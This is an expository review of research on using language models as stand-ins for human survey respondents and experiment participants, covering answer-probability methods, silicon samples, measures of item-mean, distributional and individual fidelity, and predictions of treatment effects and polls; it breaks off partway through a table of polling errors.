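# Modelling varied and irrational human behaviour with language models

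## What it means to model people with a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It learns from text that records what many people have said, chosen and argued about, so researchers have begun to use such models as stand-ins for people. A model may fill in a questionnaire, take part in a psychology experiment, or predict what a particular voter or customer will choose.

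An item is one question or choice that a study puts to many people. In persona conditioning, the researcher writes a description of a person into the prompt (the text the model receives) so that the model answers as that person. A digital twin is a model that works from a detailed record of one real person, such as a long interview. A synthetic sample is a set of model-generated respondents that replaces a human survey sample.

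### From next-word probabilities to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far: p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Out of One, Many*. After "Can you come", "home" might have a high probability and "bananas" a low one, with the reverse after "Can you eat". To write a text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures let less probable tokens through more often.

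The model's output is therefore a distribution over possible continuations, and the researcher has to decide how to turn it into an answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard method for multiple-choice questions. The prompt gives the question, lists the choices under the letters A, B and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher takes each letter's probability of being the next token and divides it by the sum for all the letters. Suppose "A" has probability 0.45, "B" has 0.15, and all other tokens together have 0.40. The answer probabilities are then 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 for A and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 for B.

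The same step works for whole phrases. For a prompt s and permitted completions c₁ to cₖ, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, compute

pᵢ = p(cᵢ | s) / Z, where Z = p(c₁ | s) + … + p(cₖ | s).

They call Z the validity rate. A low Z means that much of the probability was on text that wasn't an answer, so they reworded their prompts until Z was close to 1, and only then looked at the results. They would have reworded the prompt in the example above, where Z was 0.60.

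When a language model gives answer A a probability of 0.75, we can read the number as uncertainty about what one person would say, or as a forecast that three quarters of people would choose A. Studies that compare answer probabilities with poll or census figures rely on the second reading. The way the probability is calculated does not guarantee that this reading is correct, and only a comparison with human answers can test it.

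The letters that label answer options can distort a model's survey answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 items from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and every model favoured whichever option was labelled "A". With GPT-2, reversing the order of "male" and "female" could turn a simulated population with too many men into one with too many women. When the researchers averaged over all orderings to cancel this bias, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the item. These models are old, but the same check is still worth running on new ones.

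Another problem is that the first token of a model's reply may not be its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions* gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid option label but the answer given is C.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) also covers replies that open with "I believe the answer is", where the first token is not a label. Researchers can avoid both problems by having the model write out its answer many times and counting the results, by scoring the wording of each option instead of its letter, or by asking the model directly for the percentages. These methods can give different results, so a model's reported accuracy is specific to the method used. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call the choice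 of method a linking hypothesis and warn that a good fit to human data under one method may weaken or disappear under another.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers train a language model in phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call a model that has only been pre-trained a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Further stages adjust it towards answers that human or AI judges prefer, for instance by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers may also train it to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which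 makes it a reasoning model.

The difference between base and post-trained models matters here because many kinds of people write documents. If a prompt contains the start of an interview with a retired farmer, predicting the next lines well means predicting what such a farmer would say. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author who can write many characters, and post-training to developing one of those characters, the helpful Assistant. On this account, a post-trained model that answers "as a farmer" may in effect be the Assistant imitating a farmer.

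Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, offer that as one possible explanation of their results. They compared three base models (Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3) with their post-trained versions. The base models were better at answering as members of a population, while the post-trained models were mostly better at stating what percentage of the population gives each answer. Researchers often have to use post-trained models because developers do not release the base versions of their most capable models.

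### Heterogeneity and irrationality

Human answers are hard to imitate for two reasons. People differ from one another, which is called heterogeneity. Their choices can also be irrational, meaning that they depart from a stated standard such as maximising expected value (the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability). The same choice can be irrational by one standard and sound by another, so researchers have to say which standard they are using.

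A population can be irrational without being heterogeneous. Suppose there are 100 closed boxes, of which 50 hold $100 and 50 are empty. A person can either take $40 for certain or open one box at random and keep what is inside. The expected value of opening a box is 0.5 × $100 = $50, so anyone who maximises expected value opens one. If everyone in a population takes the $40, the population has no heterogeneity in this choice, but everyone in it is irrational by this standard.

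Suppose instead that half the people take the $40 and half open a box. Expected value doesn't account for a dislike of risk, so economists often prefer expected utility, which replaces each sum of money with its value to the person. For someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff, the box is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the certain sum is worth √40, or about 6.3, so that person takes the money. Someone who values every dollar equally opens the box. Both are maximising their expected utility, so this population is heterogeneous but not irrational.

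A variant of the gamble avoids the possible objection that changing the standard halfway is cheating. The experimenter opens all 100 boxes and pays out the average, which is $50 for certain. Attitudes to risk no longer matter, so anyone who still takes the $40 gives up $10 under either standard. If everyone takes the $40, the population is uniform and irrational.

The variant comes from an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea, which *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) describes and simulates. Oprea found that, in the aggregate, people's valuations of the riskless version departed from expected value in the same pattern as their valuations of the real lottery. He attributed this to the difficulty of the problem. Critics reply that the participants misread the instructions and thought they were facing a lottery.

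A model can capture one feature of human behaviour and miss another. If it outputs "$40" every time, it may reproduce a common bias but lose all the variety in people's answers. A model that splits its answers evenly may match the population's proportions and still assign the wrong choice to each person. Some of the spread in human data also arises because the same person may choose differently when asked again.

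### The first studies, 2022–2023

Three papers that appeared within about six months set the pattern for later work. In August 2022 Aher and colleagues asked whether language models could reproduce well-known experiments. They made up participants by combining "Mr." or "Ms." with 500 surnames. One experiment was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, yet people typically reject unfair ones. The acceptance rates from text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family, followed the human pattern closely, whereas the smallest model's rates hardly changed with the size of the offer. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every electric shock they were told to give,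 compared with 26 of 40 people in the original.

The models simulated people poorly on general-knowledge questions, and the newer models did worse. With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly correct answers to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium, whereas real people guess and their guesses vary. Aher and colleagues called this mismatch the hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that training for truthfulness had caused it.

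Argyle and colleagues followed in September 2022 with a paper that used GPT-3 to simulate voters. For each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as race, age, ideology and party. They then added the words "In 2016, I voted for", changing the year to match the election, and recorded the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates.

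The backstories also correct for the fact that the writers of the training text are not representative of the electorate. If V is the vote and B the backstory, the distribution of votes in the population is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), summed over backstories. The model has to supply only P(V | B), because P(B) comes from the survey. The paper calls the result a silicon sample.

| Election | Mean probability of a Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Same vote, all respondents | Same vote, pure independents |
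|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The averages were close in 2012 but six points apart in 2020, the only election after GPT-3's training text ended. Yet agreement on individual votes was highest in 2020, so a model can match individual votes better even as its average becomes less accurate. Much of this agreement probably comes from the party named in the backstory, since it reached 97% among strong partisans and fell towards chance among independents. Argyle and colleagues claimed a match only for groups and said they did not expect one for each individual.

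Economic theory has long used *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational agent whom the theorist endows with money, information and preferences. John Horton's January 2023 paper, which later gained two co-authors, proposed treating a language model in the same way and called it *Homo silicus*. One of the paper's simulations uses a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the survey's respondents had called the increase unfair or very unfair.

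In the current version of the paper, GPT-4 answers the question with personas from socialist to libertarian and with several price rises. Left-wing personas judged the rise more harshly than right-wing ones, and larger rises generally got worse ratings. But in about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were identical, which is hard to imagine with 100 real people. Horton and colleagues present such simulations as closer to theory than to data, and useful for deciding which human experiments to run.

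Later evidence has been mixed, according to a 25-study review cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from a newer model, GPT-5.4, still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

### Why accuracy matters

How much error is tolerable depends on the use. Studies of people are slow and expensive, and *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes researchers who use language models to run pilot studies and estimate how many participants they will need. A mistake at that stage does little harm, because the human study that follows will expose it. When a synthetic sample replaces the human one, any error ends up in the published percentages. Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher, told Miller that in most cases users cannot yet be confident that their purpose is close enough to one the model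 has been checked for.

Governments and firms would also like to try out a policy before adopting it. Horton and colleagues simulated an employer choosing a dishwasher from applicants with different experience and wage demands, then imposed a minimum wage. On average, the simulated choices shifted towards more experienced applicants, as real employers' choices did in a field experiment. Knowing the direction helps a policymaker, but the size of the effect and its distribution also matter, and a simulation in which everybody reacts the same way cannot show who loses from the policy.

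An AI assistant has a harder task, since it serves one user at a time and the average person's wishes may be a poor guide to what that user wants. Aher and colleagues give the example of a science tutor built on a model in which every student knows the melting point of aluminium. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which Alice, aged five, estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, Alice divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts that to 166 days. A tutor that expected this of five-year-olds would make its lessons far too hard.

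## Three levels of accuracy and how each is measured

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels at which a model's predictions can match human answers. A model has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction for each item equals the average human answer, called the item mean. It has distributional fidelity if its predictions for each item also have the same spread and shape as the human answers, regardless of which person gives which answer. It has individual fidelity if it correctly predicts each person's deviation, which is the difference between that person's answer and the item mean.

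A polling firm that wants the average rating of a policy needs only item-mean fidelity. If it wants to know how many people strongly oppose the policy, it also needs distributional fidelity. A digital twin needs individual fidelity, because it stands in for one particular person. Researchers have tested individual fidelity least. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that argue for using language models as stand-ins for people. In 35 of them, the strongest test concerned averages or other group results, and in 11 it concerned distributions. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several items.

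### The parts of an answer

Suppose the item mean is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Maria answers 75. Her deviation is +15. Some of that may be a general habit: if she tends to answer 5 points above other people whatever the item, those 5 points are her person signal. Suppose also that her answers to this item would average 72 if researchers could ask her many times. That is 12 points above the item mean, and her general habit explains only 5 of them. The other 7 are person-by-item signal, the stable part of her answer to this item that her general tendency does not explain. The last 3 points are noise, which would differ the next time:

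75 = 60 (item mean) + 5 (person signal) + 7 (person-by-item signal) + 3 (noise).

Ahn and colleagues illustrate person-by-item signal with someone who likes jazz more than most people but dislikes cilantro. Averaging over both items would hide what is distinctive about that person.

Items often have different response scales, so the same researchers first convert every answer x to 100 × (x − a)/(b − a), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible answers. A 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes 66.7.

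### Asking the same people twice

Maria's single answer of 75 gives no clue to how much of her deviation would recur. To find out, researchers put the same items to the same people a second time and analyse the results with generalizability theory, a statistical framework from the 1960s for dividing the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. For person p, item i and occasion t, the model is

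zₚᵢₜ = μ + τᵢ + θₚ + γₚᵢ + ηₚₜ + κᵢₜ + εₚᵢₜ.

Here μ is the average of all answers and τᵢ is the item's distance from it. The person signal is θₚ and the person-by-item signal is γₚᵢ. ηₚₜ allows for someone who answers everything a little higher on one day than on another, and κᵢₜ for an item whose average changes between occasions. εₚᵢₜ is the remainder, and noise consists of η and ε. κ is the same for everyone, so it disappears when researchers subtract each occasion's item means from that occasion's answers.

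Comparing pairs of deviations from the same person separates these parts. Two deviations on different items and occasions have only θ in common, so their covariance (how much they rise and fall together across people) estimates the variance of θ. Two deviations on the same item on different occasions share both θ and γ. Subtracting the first covariance from the covariance of this second pair therefore leaves the variance of γ. The rest of the variance is noise. In practice, statistical software estimates all the variances together.

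If noise is unrelated to anything a predictor could use, no predictor can explain it. The share of stable signal is then the test-retest ceiling:

ceiling = [Var(θ) + Var(γ)] / [Var(θ) + Var(γ) + Var(η) + Var(ε)].

This is also the correlation between people's first and second deviations. Measuring it requires a dataset with repeated questions. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions in three waves, and a fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions. Ahn and colleagues estimate the ceiling at 61.2% for 49 of the repeated items, which were asked a median of about four weeks apart. Most of that 61.2% is person-by-item signal.

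A person's own earlier answer predicts their later answer less accurately than the ceiling allows, because the earlier answer also contains noise. The share of variance it explains is the square of the retest correlation, which here is 0.612², or about 37%.

The ceiling also depends on what people are asked and when. In the same data, stable signal made up about 75% of the variance for ten items on people's own support for policies, but only about 52% for 29 items outside the policy task. A longer gap between repeated questions gives opinions time to change, and the model counts that change as noise. After a very short gap, people may remember their earlier answers.

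In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked people questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and repeated them two weeks later. For 108 of 131 items, the consistency of people's answers was higher than an earlier reliability estimate from panels interviewed two years apart.

Simulated respondents can be too consistent when they retake a test. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), they answered the same psychological scales 20 times. With GPT-5.4, their scores had a reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.78 in published human studies. A synthetic sample meant to resemble one round of a survey should reproduce the random variation in people's answers as well as their opinions.

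### Three predictors and six answers

In a small example on a scale from 0 to 100, three people each answer two items, and three predictors try to match them.

| | Item A: persons 1, 2, 3 | Item B: persons 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Predictor 1 | 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Predictor 2 | 90, 70, 80 | 30, 10, 20 |
| Predictor 3 | 75, 80, 85 | 15, 20, 25 |

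All three predictors have item-mean fidelity, since their averages are 80 and 20. Predictor 1 does not distinguish between people. Predictor 2 also has distributional fidelity, but it assigns every answer to the wrong person. Predictor 3 puts people in the right order but halves each person's deviation from the average, so it comes closest to individual fidelity without reaching it.

Suppose that a few weeks later the same people answer 70, 90, 80 to item A and 20, 10, 30 to item B. The item means have not moved, and the correlation between the first and second deviations is 0.5. (Three people are far too few for a real estimate. With so few, Predictor 3 can match the first answers better than a ceiling of 0.5 allows, by luck.)

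The ranking of the predictors changes with the measure:

| Measure | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 6.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy | 0.933 | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| Accuracy divided by retest accuracy | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Correlation across people, for one item | undefined | −0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation across items, for one person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared correlation of deviations | undefined | 0.25 | 1 |
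| Standard deviation relative to the human one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 6.7 | 0 | 3.3 |

### Error and accuracy

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between a prediction ẑ and an answer z. Dividing it by the range of the scale gives the usual accuracy score:

accuracy = 1 − (mean of |ẑ − z|) / range.

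*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 while their digital twin answers 6. The accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For a question with two possible answers, the accuracy is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

This score is easy to interpret, but Peng and colleagues found that even answers drawn at random scored 0.629 across the outcomes in their studies. Accuracy can also be high when a predictor uses no information about the individual. Predictor 1 scores 0.933 because people's answers lie near the item means, and it scores higher than Predictor 2, whose answers look far more like those of a real group.

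Accuracy also changes little when a model gets better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict people's answers on one outcome, feeling a lack of control, from either their demographic details or a long record of their earlier answers. With the record instead of the demographic details, the correlation between predictions and answers across people rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

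Many researchers divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / retest accuracy.

The reason is sound because some questions are hard for anyone to predict. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares 68 questions from Toubia and colleagues' dataset and finds that the model tended to be less accurate on those that people answered inconsistently (the rank correlation between human consistency and model accuracy was 0.64).

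Dividing by people's retest accuracy still leaves random guessing with a high score. Toubia and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71.72% for twins built on GPT-4.1-mini and 81.72% for people's retest, a ratio of about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.17%, or about 72% on the same normalised scale.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. In the example, people's second answers differ from their first by 6.7 points on average, which is the same as Predictor 1's error. Predictor 1 therefore scores 100%, even though it cannot distinguish one person from another. Predictor 3 scores 104%.

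This happens because an earlier answer contains noise of its own. If the variance of deviations is the sum of signal S and noise N, the earlier answer has a mean squared error of 2N, and the item mean has one of S + N. The item mean is therefore the better predictor by this measure whenever noise is larger than signal.

### Correlations

To check whether a model distinguishes people, researchers can take one item and correlate predictions with answers across the people who answered it:

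rᵢ = Corr(zₚᵢ, ẑₚᵢ), taken over persons p.

The item mean is the same for everyone, so it cannot raise this correlation. Predictor 1's correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary, and Peng and colleagues enter a 0 in such cases. They then apply Fisher's z-transformation, a standard way to make correlations suitable for averaging, and average over items.

This correlation does not depend on the level or scale of the predictions, so Predictor 3 would still score 1 on item A if it answered 5, 10 and 15. Errors in level and scale hardly matter for some purposes. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can use some human answers to correct a shift common to all predictions and still benefit from the correct ordering of people. Such a correction cannot supply information about individuals that the predictions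 lack.

The correlation can also run the other way, across items for one person:

rₚ = Corr(zₚᵢ, ẑₚᵢ), taken over items i.

All three predictors score 1 for everybody, because each gives item A a higher answer than item B. With two items the correlation can only be 1 or −1, but adding items does not remove the problem. Any predictor that gives higher answers to the questions most people answer high will do well. Ahn and colleagues calculated that, in the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, other people's item means had an average correlation of 0.415 with a person's answers. A high correlation across items is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell one voter from another, and it should not be compared with a correlation across people.

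Ahn and colleagues combine all persons and items in one number. They subtract the human item mean z̄ᵢ from both answers and predictions, and then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations:

R² = Corr²(zₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ, ẑₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ), taken over all pairs of person and item.

This squared correlation is the number to compare with the test-retest ceiling. Squaring removes the sign, so Predictor 2 scores 0.25 even though its deviations correlate negatively with the human ones. The unsquared correlation should therefore be reported too. Correlation also ignores scale, so Predictor 3 scores 1 with only half the human spread.

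The score also depends on which mean the researcher subtracts from the predictions. Suppose Predictor 3 answered 85, 90 and 95 to item A and kept its answers to item B. If the researcher subtracted the human means, the predictor's score would fall from 1 to 0.40, because its answers would be 10 points too high on item A but not on item B. If the researcher subtracted the predictor's own means, the score would stay at 1. The first method counts errors in the item means as well as errors about people, while the second counts only errors about people.

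A further refinement estimates how well predictions would correlate with answers if neither contained noise. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(human reliability × model reliability).

Park and colleagues applied this correction to simulations run with Claude Opus 5.5, using how consistently people answered when retested after two weeks and how consistent the model was between runs. On survey items with ordered answers, the correction raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74 for the simulations that had the most information about each person. The corrected figure describes agreement with people's stable views, so it overstates how well the simulations predict the answer a person gives on a particular day.

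### Distances between distributions

Distributional measures compare the proportion of people who choose each answer, pₖ, with the model's proportion or probability for the same answer, qₖ. The simplest is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

Total variation distance is the smallest share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions equal. It treats all answers as equally far apart, which is reasonable for a choice between political parties but discards information when the answers are on a rating scale. Predictors 1 and 3 both score 0.67, although Predictor 3's answers of 75 and 85 are much closer than Predictor 1's to the human answers of 70 and 90.

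The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(p, q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ).

If the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose, the divergence is infinite. This happens with Predictors 1 and 3, which never output 70. The result also depends on the order of p and q. This order penalises the model most for giving too little probability to answers that people choose, while the reverse order penalises it most for giving answers that people rarely or never choose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Plausible but Not Valid* uses item by item, avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Like total variation, both divergences ignore how far apart the answers are.

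The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, takes account of that. For two samples of equal size n, the researcher sorts each from lowest to highest and averages the gaps:

W₁ = (1/n) Σ |z₍ₖ₎ − ẑ₍ₖ₎|, where (k) marks the k-th lowest value.

On item A, Predictor 1 is off by 10, 0 and 10, an average of 6.7, and Predictor 3 is off by 5, 0 and 5, an average of 3.3. This measure only works for answers with a meaningful order and spacing, so it does not suit a list of religions or brands.

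A variant that squares the gaps before averaging them also shows where two distributions differ. Ahn and colleagues split it as follows:

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ).

The μ terms are the two means, the σ terms are the two standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the sorted values. The three parts measure differences in location, spread and shape. For Predictor 3 on item A, the whole squared distance of 16.7 comes from spread. A model that predicts middle answers for everyone when people are split between the extremes would also differ in shape, and stretching its answers wouldn't necessarily correct the shape.

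Researchers often report spread on its own, as the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion, which is a fault in a synthetic sample but can be right when predicting individuals. A predictor that can explain a quarter of the variance in people's deviations minimises squared error when its predictions have half the human standard deviation. Wider predictions would look more realistic as a group but would predict individuals less accurately.

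Every one of these distances gives Predictor 2 a perfect score, because none of them depends on who gave which answer.

Sampling error also limits how small a measured distance can get. Two random groups drawn from the same population will not give identical answers, so even a perfect simulation would show some distance from a human sample. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) estimates this minimum distance, the human floor, by applying the same measure to two human subsamples of equal size. Once a model reaches the floor, the data cannot show any further improvement in its accuracy.

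### Log-likelihood

When a model gives probabilities instead of single answers, researchers can score the probability it gave to what each person actually said:

mean log-likelihood = average of log qₚ(zₚ), taken over persons p.

Here qₚ is the model's distribution for person p, and scores nearer zero are better. If the model uses the same distribution q for everyone, the score equals −H(p) − KL(p, q), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy of the human answers, a measure of how varied they are. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the best shared prediction is the human distribution. With three equally common answers, this prediction scores log(1/3), or −1.10. A model can improve on that only by using information about individuals. If it gave a probability of 0.8 to each person's actual answer, it would score log 0.8, or −0.22.

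Log-likelihood can thus reflect both distributional and individual fidelity, but a single score does not separate them and has to be compared with the score of the human distribution. As with KL divergence, one confident wrong prediction can ruin the average, and the measure penalises a near miss on a rating scale as much as a distant one.

Park and colleagues used a related measure, the Brier score, which averages squared errors in the probabilities and so stays finite. They compared this score with the one obtained by predicting the sample's answer distribution for each person on the item.

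### The shuffle test

Researchers can test directly whether a score depends on knowledge of individuals by randomly reassigning the predictions for an item among the people who answered it, then computing the score again. This breaks the link between each prediction and its person but leaves the average and the distribution unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that a set of predictions could even reproduce the average effect of an experiment after such a reassignment.

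In the example, shuffling the predictions leaves Predictor 1's error at 6.7. Predictor 3's error rises from 3.3 to 7.8, averaged over all possible orders, so its score depended on matching predictions to the right people. Predictor 2's error falls from 13.3 to 8.9, which means its original assignment was worse than chance, but its error is still larger than Predictor 1's. Varied predictions increase error unless they are matched to the right people, so a developer who selects models by mean error alone will tend to favour uniform ones.

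Ahn and colleagues ran the shuffle test on GPT-4.1's predictions from Peng and colleagues' studies, with 10,000 random reassignments within each study. The squared correlation of deviations was 4.44% with the correct pairing and never above 0.036% with a random one. The predictions therefore contained information about particular people, though passing the test does not mean they contained much.

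### The item-mean baseline

The item-mean baseline measures how much accuracy is possible without any information about the person. It predicts each person's answer to an item by averaging other people's answers to the same item. Ahn and colleagues divide participants into five groups and predict each group's answers from the item means of the other four, so nobody's own answer is used to predict it.

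This precaution makes a large difference with three people, but the difference would be negligible with 2,000. Predictor 1 used means that included the answers it was predicting. If each prediction is instead the mean of the other two people's answers, the predictions for item A become 85, 80 and 75, and the mean error rises from 6.7 to 10.

Those predictions also fall as the person's own answer rises, but only because that answer has been left out. Their squared correlation with the answers is a perfect but meaningless 1, so the baseline should be scored by error or accuracy instead.

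Predictor 3 is more accurate than the baseline, and Predictor 2 is less accurate. The language models were also less accurate than the baseline in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. Six of the studies they reviewed tested individual predictions, and none had reported this comparison.

Scores that count exact matches need a different baseline, which is the most common answer to each item. On Park and colleagues' survey items, this answer was right 59.3% of the time, compared with 35% for random guessing and 79.5% for people repeating their own answers in a retest. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be almost no improvement on predicting the most common answer for everyone.

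The baseline requires human answers to the same item, and researchers usually run a simulation because nobody has collected those answers. Some researchers leave such baselines out of their evaluations for this reason, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. The objection that the baseline is unfair to the model is stronger when choosing a method for a new question, where the baseline would not exist, than when using the baseline as a diagnostic. A study that checks a model against real people already has their answers, and without the comparison readers can't tell whether a high score comes from knowledge of the person or of the question.

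## Predicting averages and the effects of experiments

A language model that accurately predicts the average answer to each question is good enough for a poll that reports only averages. It is also good enough for a health agency that wants to know which of two leaflets persuades more people to get vaccinated. The agency wants to know a treatment effect, which researchers measure by randomly assigning people to two groups, showing each group something different, and subtracting one group's average answer from the other's.

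The effect of an experiment can be easier to predict than averages, because the effect is the difference between two groups' averages, and an error that is the same for both groups cancels out. Suppose 50% of people support a policy without reading a leaflet and 54% support it after reading one, and a model predicts 60% and 64%. Both averages are 10 points too high, but the predicted effect of 4 points is right. A model that instead predicts 52% for both groups is only 2 points off on each average but misses the effect. Success at predicting effects is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace a poll, which measures averages.

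### Simulating 70 survey experiments

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 American survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. Every experiment used a nationally representative sample. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans in advance, so they had less freedom to search the data for striking results.

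Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to the material in each experiment. They calculated effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions, as they would with human data. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.85 across the 476 effects in the study's 2024 working paper. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which is a demanding comparison because averaging forecasts cancels some individual errors.

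GPT-4 might have read the results of some experiments during training. The researchers therefore checked separately the studies that had not been published or posted publicly by the model's training cutoff. The correlation remained high (0.90 in the working paper), which memory of the results cannot explain. GPT-4 may still have read about similar, older experiments, but so has any human expert who makes a forecast. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also produced high correlations. This makes the work easier for other researchers to repeat, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

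The predictions had one systematic fault, which was that they overestimated the size of the effects.

### Right order, wrong size

Predicted effects can be too large and still correlate strongly with the real ones, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Suppose four treatments really raise support by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1, but the average error is 2.5 points, as large as the average real effect.

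Someone who only wants to choose the best of the four treatments loses nothing. A researcher who uses the predictions to plan a human experiment could lose a lot. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, a two-group experiment needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. With σ at 20 points, a predicted effect of 4 points calls for 400 people per group. If the real effect is 2 points, the experiment needs 1,600 per group, and with only 400 it has about a 29% chance of detecting anything.

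If a model exaggerated every effect by the same factor, researchers could estimate that factor from past experiments and divide by it. This correction is less reliable when the exaggeration varies by topic, because the right factor for a new experiment is then unknown.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large studies that compare many treatments at once, often ones with the same goal. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

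Part of the drop may occur because the effects of similar treatments differ less, which lowers the correlation even if the predictions are equally accurate. Suppose each prediction equals the real effect plus an unrelated error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the real effects come from very different experiments and have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is 4/√(4² + 2²), or 0.89. If they come from similar treatments and have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45. Similar treatments are therefore harder to rank, which is a problem for a government choosing among ten versions of a reminder letter.

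The researchers surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. The researchers then used their archives to assess several of these uses, including pilot testing, choosing which interventions to try, and identifying published effects that need replication.

### Estimating public opinion

Pollsters need the level of an answer rather than a difference between groups, so an error shared across groups does not cancel out. Verasight, a company that sells access to human survey panels, has published a series of tests of synthetic polls. The company would benefit commercially if synthetic polls failed, but its reports describe the methods in detail and include results that favour the models.

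Morris ran the first of these tests in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* and found average errors from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the language model. In a later test, GPT-5.2 had an average error of 14.5 points across 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other subjects. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) recount these results in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* and describe their attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll they could.

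The researchers began with 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that records demographics but not politics. They fitted statistical models to about 15,000 interviews from Verasight's panel and used them to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. They then gave GPT-5.4 each profile and had it assign a probability to every answer to 16 questions. They weighted the profiles to match the population and compared the totals with real survey results.

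| Question | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, Democrat or Republican | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
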